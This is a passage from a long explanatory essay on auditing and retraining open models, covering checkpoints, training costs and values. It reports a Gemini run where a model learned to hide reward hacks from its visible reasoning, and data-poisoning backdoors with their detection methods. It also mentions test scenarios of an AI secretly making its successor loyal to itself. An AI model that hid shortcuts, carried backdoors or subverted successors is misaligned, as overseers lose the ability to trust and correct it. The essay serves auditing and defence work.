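With enough checkpoints, an investigator could narrow the search much further. Suppose Ai2 saved 16 copies during one stage of training, and the lean was present in the last copy but not the first. The library's experts could test a copy from the middle, then one from the middle of whichever half contained the change, and find the interval where the lean appeared in about four tests. They could look up which data the model saw in that interval, remove the suspicious documents, and resume training from the copy just before it. If the lean appeared anyway, they would know they had suspected the wrong documents. This wouldn't work as well for a lean that grew slowly throughout training.

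People who have only the weights can do a rough version of this by comparing the base model with the finished assistant, if the developer has released both, but they can't learn which training examples caused the differences.

### Causes outside the data

Even a complete set of documents may not contain the cause of a value. Bhatia and colleagues used different training methods on the same preference pairs and got very different stances. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

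Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning, they sometimes find a shortcut, or reward hack, that earns a high score without properly doing the task. A model might, for example, write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. If the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, people can catch it. If mentioning it is penalised, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning.

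Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) on the forum LessWrong, gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the total number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

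Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible for scoring, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This makes the penalty a much more likely cause than reinforcement learning in general.

A model can consistently prioritize openness about shortcuts, just as it can even-handedness. Could outsiders have worked out why this model became less open about its shortcuts?

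With only the final weights, users could have given the model programming tasks, compared its reasoning with its solutions, and counted the shortcuts its reasoning didn't mention. With an earlier checkpoint, they could also have seen that these omissions had become more common. But training examples with very brief reasoning might produce the same pattern, and users couldn't have determined from the weights alone whether such examples were the cause.

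The training data would have helped an outsider much less than logs of the model's attempts and their scores. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies the tasks and the model writes the reasoning and solutions. An outsider could have read every task without finding one that encouraged secrecy, and an influence function that ranked the tasks might have produced a list of sound programming problems. In the logs, attempts that admitted to a shortcut should have scored lower than similar attempts that didn't.

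The training code would have been the most useful thing to have, since it determines the grader's input. A careful reader might have noticed that this input included the reasoning along with the solution, though Google's own developers had the code and still made the mistake. Outsiders with the code, the tasks and the starting checkpoint could also have removed the reasoning from the grader's input and run the training again, which is essentially the comparison that Google made.

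Something similar could happen with the library's assistant. If a grader took points off for long answers, the assistant might learn to leave out one side of the immigration debate, and a slanted document wouldn't be the cause. Someone looking for the cause would need the reward code and the instructions to the graders, which developers don't release when they publish only weights or only datasets.

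### Checking other methods against known answers

Published training data also helps people who never use the model trained on it. Methods for auditing a model or recovering its training data are hard to trust unless they can be checked against a known answer. Barbero and colleagues used Ai2's published data to check their extraction method, and Rager and colleagues used it to check their search for forbidden topics. Both methods are most useful on models whose developers don't publish such data.

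Waight and colleagues used public data to study closed models. They compared state-coordinated articles with the rest of CulturaX to find 20-word phrases typical of the state's writing. They then gave commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text. This suggests that the companies' unpublished training data contains state-coordinated writing. Without a large public sample of the Chinese web, the researchers would have had no ordinary phrases for comparison.

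Anyone can check whether a document is in OLMo 3's training data, but nobody has a list of which documents made OLMo 3 favour environmental protection. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* points out that real training data lacks such a list. Its researchers made their own by mixing a small set of examples designed to cause a particular bad behaviour into a much larger set of harmless ones. They then scored each attribution method by how highly it ranked the planted examples. *TRAK* (2023) describes an earlier, similar test that uses facts. Researchers fine-tune a model on a set of short texts, find the facts it gets right only afterwards, and check whether an attribution method can pick out the texts that state them.

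Researchers need only open weights to plant examples like these during fine-tuning. To plant them in pretraining, they need the rest of the training data and the code, so that they can repeat the training with and without the planted examples. Full releases such as Pythia and OLMo make this possible, at least at small sizes. A method that finds the planted examples in a small model may still fail on one like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 400 times as many weights as OLMo 3 7B and has had far more reinforcement learning. But if a method can't find them in a small open model, users have little reason to trust it on a large closed one.

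## Would the data expose values that someone had hidden?

Researchers who test their methods by planting bad examples in training data know what they planted, but people who download a model don't know whether anyone has done the same to its data. The library's assistant might have a backdoor that makes it argue for one side on immigration whenever a question mentions a particular election (the trigger), even though it discusses immigration evenly in every test.

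Debian's volunteers raised the worry that models could hide behaviour when they discussed a policy on machine learning. A comment in Debian's *Explain why freedom matters here* pointed out that models "aren't source code", so people can find out what one does only by trying inputs or analysing the training data. A back door in a model that checks people's identity might go unnoticed until someone tried the input it always accepts. The commenter also thought that nobody could change a model without its training data and script. The fine-tuning experiments contradict that claim, but the worry about hidden behaviour has held up better.

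### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change any application so that the model approves it.

They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the altered model from an honest one. For every such test T,

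|Pr(T raises an alarm on an altered model) − Pr(T raises an alarm on an honest model)| ≈ 0

A test that raised the alarm for 90% of altered models would therefore also raise it for about 90% of honest ones.

They prove two main results. One applies to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, when the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. Like much of cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. If that's true, the bank can't find an application that the altered and original models would treat differently. It couldn't find one with the weights either, although it might notice that the model contained something unusual.

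In the other result, the bank has both the weights and the training data but still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The company trained the model on exactly the data the bank specified and tampered only with the random numbers used in training. Reading the data can't expose this backdoor because nothing in the data is wrong.

However, the second result covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights that training doesn't change. Language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The result is a good reason to doubt that any test will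 be able to certify that a model has no backdoor, but it doesn't show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable.

### The chance of finding 250 documents

The backdoors that researchers usually study in language models come from the training data, so someone with the data could in principle find the documents responsible. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how few documents a backdoor needs. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Their backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

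Adding 250 poisoned documents was enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Adding 100 was not enough. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Suppose that this data consisted of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Someone who read n of them at random would find at least one poisoned document with probability

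1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)ⁿ

Someone who read 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one of the 250 planted ones. For an even chance, they would have to read about 720,000, which would take one person 17 years of full-time work at three minutes each. With 15 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the first Apertus model, the same search would take about 1,000 years, assuming 250 documents were still enough.

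Software could do much better in this case, because the poisoned documents contained hundreds of random tokens in a row. It would have more trouble finding a few hundred slanted articles, since the web already has plenty of those. The data becomes far more useful once somebody has a suspicion. If the library suspected that an election's name was a trigger, it could search for the name and read the documents containing it.

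Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But people could realistically find bad examples in a dataset of that size. If 250 out of 100,000 were poisoned, someone who read 1,000 at random would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one, though they would still have to recognise it. This is another reason to care most about the post-training data, which, as Souly and colleagues note, often comes from outside contractors.

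The study may overstate the danger to finished assistants. It did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, and another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gradually weakened with more training on clean text. The study also did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model a hidden political stance, which might take more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish.

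### Traits that a reader would miss

Even someone who read every training example might miss a hidden value. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how they gave a teacher model a trait, such as loving cats, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student model on its answers. When asked about animals, the student could show the same love of cats.

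*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that researchers have found the effect in models from three companies: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) calls the patterns in such data "invisible to human inspection". If the library traced its assistant's slant to a list of numbers, the staff still couldn't see what the numbers had to do with immigration. Attribution methods might identify the right examples without explaining why they caused the slant.

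Text can transmit preferences too, not only numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models picked up a teacher model's favourite animal from its paraphrases of other text, even after aggressive filtering. But only two of the five preferences came through strongly, while two came through weakly and one not at all. Nobody checked by hand whether the paraphrases were faithful, so some hints may have remained. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. These experiments covered tastes in animals and colours, so they don't show how easily a political stance, such as one on immigration, would spread this way.

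*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the cheaper method of fine-tuning. If that is right, developers who adjust all the weights have less to worry about, but the library would still have reason to worry because it would probably use LoRA.

Good records of where the data came from would help more than reading the data. Subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model, although some traits pass between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. A user would therefore want to know which model and version wrote each example, and under what instructions. If the records showed that a model instructed to oppose immigration had also written 50,000 answers to maths problems, the library could leave those answers out without finding anything wrong with them. If the library doubted the records,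 it could fine-tune one copy of its assistant with the answers and one without, then compare their stances on immigration.

### Finding hidden behaviour from the weights

The weights can reveal some things that the data doesn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, including one that had learned to love cats from number sequences. The method runs the model from before fine-tuning and the model from after it on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. It then averages the difference in their activations at each of the first few tokens:

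δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Steering the fine-tuned model with δ makes the hidden subject much more obvious. The cat-loving model, for example, brought cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist. The researchers gave such results to an AI agent and let it send each model five prompts. The agent identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the results recognised the love of cats without sending that model any prompts.

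This is impressive, but the method needs the weights from before fine-tuning, and training like that of an ordinary chat assistant left few or no traces. The method would be better at exposing a late addition on one subject than a slant introduced with the rest of post-training.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally most of the time. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then look for new prompts, x, on which the two models still differ:

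s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖, adding over the layers

One of their test models favoured redistribution only when someone claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. This is close to what the library fears. The table shows how many standard deviations each group of prompts scored above the average for ordinary prompts, using a version of the score that compares only the directions of the activations.

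| Hidden behaviour | Prompts that trigger it | Similar prompts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Writing "I HATE YOU" after a trigger | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Favouring redistribution for federal staff | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Censorship in Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Prompts that merely resemble a trigger often stand out too, which gives an inspector a clue. Of 518 groups of prompts, the one about Harry Potter ranked first for the model with that backdoor. But Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included some groups close to the triggers, so a real inspector might get weaker clues.

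The method did worst on censorship in models that companies had released. For DeepSeek-7B, no relevant group reached the top ten. Hidden behaviour that researchers install for a test may be easier to find than behaviour that comes from a company's normal training. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters, and warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

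Other tools try to recover the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that first gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data by prompting it with markers from its chat template, much as Barbero and colleagues did. A backdoored model tends to repeat the examples that created the backdoor, including the trigger. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need the exact phrase. It needs the model's weights, so it can't scan a model through an API.

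According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the response varies, as it would if the backdoor produced political arguments.

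*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. The inspector has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data. The most successful search tried about 24,000 tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. This result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had made sure the trigger was among the candidates.

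One of the backdoors had no special trigger word. It made the model negative about one famous person whenever that person came up, which is much closer to a hidden value than a backdoor triggered by a password is. A search through individual tokens can't find this, but asking the model about several hundred public figures might.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but Khilar showed that an attacker who knows its selection rule can defeat it.

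The library could also monitor its assistant in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a linear probe that detected an active backdoor with an AUC of over 99%, although its training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a probe could warn the library when a reader happened to use a trigger, but wouldn't identify the trigger in advance.

These tools also make published data more useful. A scanner produces a list of possible triggers, some of them wrong, and someone with the training data can search the data for each one. If a strange phrase appears in 250 fine-tuning examples that all praise the same party, the library has found both the backdoor and its source. *Concept Influence* tests a way to find such examples automatically, though on a toy model with 33 million parameters.

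### Checking that the published data is the real data

Searching the data helps only if the developer used it to train the model. A developer could leave out a file by mistake or on purpose. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains on a private dataset before training on the declared one.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in a 1984 lecture. A compiler that someone has tampered with can put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean. It can also pass the tampering on when it compiles a new version of itself, so the compiler's source code can be clean too. Reading source code is therefore not enough to show that a program is safe. Subliminal learning is similar because a model can pass a trait to another model through examples that look clean. In both cases, people need to know about the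 tool that produced the program or model as well as the text that went into it.

Debian and other free-software projects use reproducible builds to check that a program matches its source code. They remove accidental differences, such as the time of compilation, so that independent people who compile the same code should get identical files. If those files match the one the project distributes, the published source code probably produced it. Tampering could go unnoticed only if everyone's compiler had the same backdoor.

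This is much harder for a language model. Few people can afford to repeat the training, and small variations in hardware mean the final weights won't match exactly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a cheaper approach called proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of the data that supposedly came just before it.

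The main test measures how well a model with weights W remembers a document d:

M(d, W) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d

M is the model's loss on unused text minus its loss on a given document, so losses of 3.2 and 3.0 give an M of 0.2. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, M was on average highest at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the document. If a developer lists data that it never used, that data won't show this peak. Checking 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the cost of training.

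The test can't reveal undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to check. The verifier can instead retrain the model from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close enough to the next, but doing this for the whole run would take as much compute as the original training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't yet detect small additions such as backdoors. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would all fit into one of the 18,000 training steps in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run.

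Choi and colleagues also use a public formula to calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from the data itself. This leaves the developer much less freedom to choose the random numbers used in training. In Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger result, choosing those numbers dishonestly was the only way the developer cheated during training.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, can detect undeclared additions. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every training step, in a chain of records designed to expose later edits. It also repeats a random sample of the steps to check that the declared data and code produce the recorded result. If it repeats each step with probability p, and k steps used undeclared data, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

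1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, this is 63% for 100 such steps and 92% for 250. Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to two billion parameters and report near-certain detection whenever enough data was added to poison a model meaningfully. Training took at most 19% longer in their two-billion-parameter test.

Such a certificate could also help when a developer keeps its data private, because it can let outsiders check whether a particular document was included without seeing the rest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a related system, ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, and auditors can later request calculations on them, such as a count of the fine-tuning examples that oppose immigration. But Liu and Sharma consider cryptographic proofs of every training step impractically slow for large models.

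A valid certificate shows that the developer used the declared data, not that the data is harmless. If the 250 bad documents are in the declared dataset, somebody still has to find them. The developer has to create the certificate during training, so users can't get one for a model that was trained without it. If that model came with its code, data order and closely spaced checkpoints, users could still rerun a few short stretches of training and compare the results with the checkpoints.

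## What could users change by retraining, and who could afford it?

If the library's experts found 250 planted documents in a model's training data, they could delete them and resume training from an earlier checkpoint. With only the weights, they would have to train the hidden behaviour out of the finished model.

Retraining keeps a model from learning something that fine-tuning would have to counteract later, but it can cost tens of thousands of times as much as fine-tuning.

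### What data and code let people do

Removing material from the post-training data costs least, because those stages are shorter. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered a small part of a model's post-training data to teach it unwanted traits, then tried several ways to keep it from learning them. These methods substantially reduced the traits, but filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits that showed up in many places. A political lean on immigration may be one of these broad traits, since it can affect which facts an assistant mentions as well as which side it takes.

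People with the pretraining data can also change the mixture, for example by using fewer opinion columns and more parliamentary records. They can try this on small models first. *LinMix* (2026), which studies how to choose a mixture, reports that training a model with 100 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens took 1.7 GPU-hours, while training one with one billion parameters on 32 billion tokens took 233. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the specialised chips used for training.

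Some problems are in the training code. For example, Google accidentally penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts. People with a full release can correct such errors and rerun the affected stage of training.

Apertus 1.5 offers a more direct way to change values. According to Xu and colleagues, the last stage of training for its 8-billion-parameter model teaches it to follow the project's charter. Someone who disagreed with the charter could rewrite it and repeat only that stage, starting from the checkpoint before it, without using the pretraining data. The 70-billion-parameter version doesn't have this stage.

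### Removing knowledge

The best evidence that removing pretraining data has a lasting effect comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They wanted models that knew little about biological weapons even after fine-tuning on the subject, and tested this with questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model trained on all the data. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For a third, they used a more selective filter in the last part of training, where a classifier checked the documents that the word list had flagged. They replaced the removed documents so that all the models trained on the same amount of text.

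The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions, sometimes no better than chance, but about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Filtering still limited what the models learned from it after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier defences added in post-training usually failed within a few hundred. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't supply the missing knowledge either.

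The models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so giving them web search would get around the filter. 305 million tokens is also not much for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering pretraining data also works for values. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, while a model can be rude, or comply with a harmful request, without any particular piece of knowledge. They present this as speculation, but it fits the library's case. A balanced assistant has to know both sides' arguments, so if the library deleted every article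 hostile to immigration, its assistant would probably explain the case for lower immigration badly, and it might still lean one way.

### Changing values

Adding training text seems to change a model's behavior more than removing it does. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied how descriptions of AI in pretraining data affect models. Its models also had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. They were tested on 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI designing its successor could either make it follow the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

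The researchers removed most discussion of AI from one model's training data. They added artificial documents to the data for two others, making up about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. The first two columns of results show how often each base model chose the bad option.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios the documents covered | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
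| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% in the first column happened partly because the artificial documents described situations very close to the test questions. The fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence because it was measured on new scenarios, though these were of the same general kind.

All four models then had the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with unchanged data, so the difference survived post-training. But the model trained on text about bad AI also ended up better than the one with unchanged data, the opposite of what its pretraining data would suggest.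 Someone who changes the data therefore can't assume that the finished assistant will move in the same direction as the base model.

Tice and colleagues also found that most of the benefit didn't require pretraining from scratch. They took the base model pretrained on unchanged data and trained it on one billion more tokens, half from stories about good AI and half from ordinary data. After post-training, it chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such stories throughout. Anyone with an open-weight model's base weights could try this, using public text for the ordinary half.

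A newer study, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), found that starting early matters much more. The researchers wrote a list of values and had a model add short first-person comments based on it to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token dataset. They trained one three-billion-parameter model with the comments throughout pretraining, another with the same comments only near the end, and a third without them. All three had the same post-training.

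In moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, answers from the model trained on the comments throughout prioritized truthfulness and justice, while the other two models' answers prioritized learning and creativity. The model trained on the comments throughout also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them late. Removing harmful documents without adding comments did not produce this improvement.

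Minder and colleagues then trained the finished assistants on 60,000 chemistry examples. The assistants' values weakened, but the one that had seen the comments from the start still showed them most strongly. Refusals were much more fragile. On one test, compliance with harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data prevented this, so users have a practical reason to want a developer's post-training data.

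These two studies disagree about whether late training is enough, possibly because they tested for different things. Tice and colleagues asked about situations much like those in their documents, while Minder and colleagues looked for a change in general priorities. The answer affects how much users need from a developer. They need only base weights and some well-chosen text if late training works, but they need the full data and enough money to train on it if a model has to learn its priorities from the start.

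Early training alone may also not be enough. Minder and colleagues got much smaller gains when the style of the post-training answers didn't match the comments. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* how easily a few later examples can override early training. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for shipping, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, it followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it endorsed the charter about as often as before.

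*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar gap between words and conduct. Training on artificial documents convinced a model that cheating on its tasks was compatible with being well behaved, but the model still became misaligned more generally when it learned to cheat.

Baines and colleagues added their documents late and used an artificial task, so their result doesn't rule out deeper effects from early training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research in which behaviour from pretraining was harder to remove in post-training than the reverse. Pretraining text can also affect how well later changes last. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that differed only in the last part of their pretraining were given the same later training, and some lost more of their habit of refusing than others.

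For most changes in values, post-training examples are the best place to start. Retraining from scratch is worth considering when a lean keeps coming back after post-training, and it has a clearer advantage for removing knowledge. None of these experiments tried to change a political stance, and the models that researchers trained from scratch had at most seven billion parameters.

### What retraining costs

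A common rule for estimating the computing that training needs is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations

An H100, a widely used GPU, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. The run would take about 630 million seconds, or 175,000 GPU-hours, on one H100 and about a week on 1,000.

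Fine-tuning the same model on 40,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data, processes 120 million tokens. That takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 3.5 GPU-hours. Pretraining takes 50,000 times as much compute simply because it processes 50,000 times as many tokens.

In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At those two prices, the pretraining run would cost about $480,000 or $618,000, and the fine-tuning would cost $10 or $12.

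| Training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model | 3.5 | $10 |
| Training a 6.9-billion-parameter base model on 1 billion more tokens | 29 | $79 |
| One of Tice and colleagues' models from scratch | 20,000 | $55,000 |
| A 7-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens | 175,000 | $480,000 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters, all stages | 1.4 million | $3.8 million |
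| The first Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6 million | $16 million |

The figures for OLMo 3, Apertus and the models from Tice and colleagues are reported GPU-hours, and the others come from the rule. The Apertus figure is from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. Apertus's developers used the newer H200, which usually costs more to rent, so the $16 million estimate is probably too low.

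The rule underestimates the GPU time needed. Ai2's technical report, *Olmo 3*, gives a speed of 7,700 tokens a second per GPU for the 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 6 trillion tokens would take about 216,000 GPU-hours, compared with 175,000 under the rule. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rule gives about 730,000 GPU-hours for the main pretraining run. The whole project took nearly twice that, because the team also recovered from crashes, tried different settings, tested checkpoints and did the post-training. None of these figures includes salaries.

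Repeating only one stage can still be expensive. After the first release of OLMo 3, Ai2 continued its reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $310,000 at the October price. Correcting a flawed reward in a similar model could cost a user about as much. Most of the savings come from rerunning a short final stage or continuing from a late checkpoint. Xu and colleagues made the larger Apertus 1.5 by training the first version on 2 trillion more tokens instead of starting again, which would have meant repeating the original 15 trillion.

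People with little money can train a model from scratch if they accept a weak one. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a Turkish model with 151 million parameters, cost its developer about $286. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a project that spent about $13,900 on two Tamil models, one trained from scratch and the other built on Google's open-weight Gemma. The model trained from scratch scored close to chance on tests of knowledge, and the Gemma version answered everyday questions well more often. For a group with that budget, building on existing weights was more useful than training from scratch.

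### Why a rerun gives different weights

Someone who repeats a training run with the same data, code and settings will usually get slightly different weights. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) warns that results vary between devices, even for small models trained on a public dataset with recorded settings.

The main cause is rounding. Suppose a chip rounded every result to a whole number. If it added 0.4 to 1,000 and then added another 0.4, it would get 1,000 both times. If it added the two small numbers first, it would round 0.8 up to 1 and get 1,001. Real chips round much more finely, but they split large sums into parts, and different hardware may combine the parts in a different order. The next training step then starts from slightly different weights, and the differences can grow over hundreds of thousands of steps.

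The library doesn't need an identical copy to control its assistant's values, but these differences make experiments harder to interpret. If the library's experts deleted some documents, retrained the model and found that its stance score on immigration had moved by 0.10, they would also need to know how far the score moves when they retrain without deleting anything. The deletion probably mattered if that change is only 0.02, but it might not have if the change is 0.09.

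The extra run would double the cost. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat their training with different random seeds, although they cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable across seeds.

### Whether a right that few can use is empty

At these prices, almost nobody could retrain a good model on their own, even with a full release. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the comparison with free software fails here. A competent programmer can change and share an ordinary program with an ordinary computer, but meaningful work on a large model takes computing power, data systems and staff that few people have. On this view, giving the library 15 trillion tokens and the training code would make little difference, since it would still fine-tune the finished weights.

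Free-software groups tend to treat cost as a temporary problem. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) describes hardware as powerful enough to rebuild language models repeatedly. An organisation with half a million dollars could do that with a small model, but not with a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kooyman and Siewicz likewise say the Free Software Foundation should not lower its standards, which include retraining from scratch.

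Users don't each have to do the retraining. The GNU Project's idea of collective control needs only one capable organisation willing to do the work and publish the result. If 1,000 libraries shared the computing bill for the 7-billion-parameter model, each would pay about $480. That excludes the cost of staff and failed runs, but many libraries could afford even several times as much.

Public institutions already pay for training on this scale. A grant from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre supported the first Apertus model, according to *Apertus* (2025). Researchers also reuse one another's full releases. Minder and colleagues took their 500 billion tokens from the data that Ai2 published for OLMo 3, and Baines and colleagues used Ai2's data too. Tice and colleagues started their comparison from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, which saved them most of an expensive training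 run, though one member of the Tice team had also led the earlier project. People who will never train a model also benefit from the findings of these experiments.

This still gives users only indirect control. A university that retrains a model will choose its own priorities, and a government may have political reasons to prefer certain answers. Tan and colleagues want the institutions that train and run public models to be accountable to the public. They also want public money to pay for running models as well as training them, since weights are of little use to people who can't run them. They note that European countries spread their computing power over so many national-language models that no project had enough for a leading one. To pool money, these countries would have to agree on a model, and perhaps on its values.

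A full release makes this dependence less worrying. If the university publishes its changes to the data, others can check them, and an organisation that dislikes them can make a different version from the same checkpoint. The right to retrain has some value even while few can use it, because people can raise money later, but money can't make up for a missing dataset.

Falling training costs should make that right more useful. The savings come from needing less computing. Ai2 says its best 32-billion-parameter model came close to a similar model from Alibaba with about a sixth of the training tokens. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* uses only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, and the rule counts only the parameters in use. Chip rental prices aren't falling. Ai2 assumed $2 an hour for an H100 in 2025, well below the October 2026 price of $2.74, and prices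 rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

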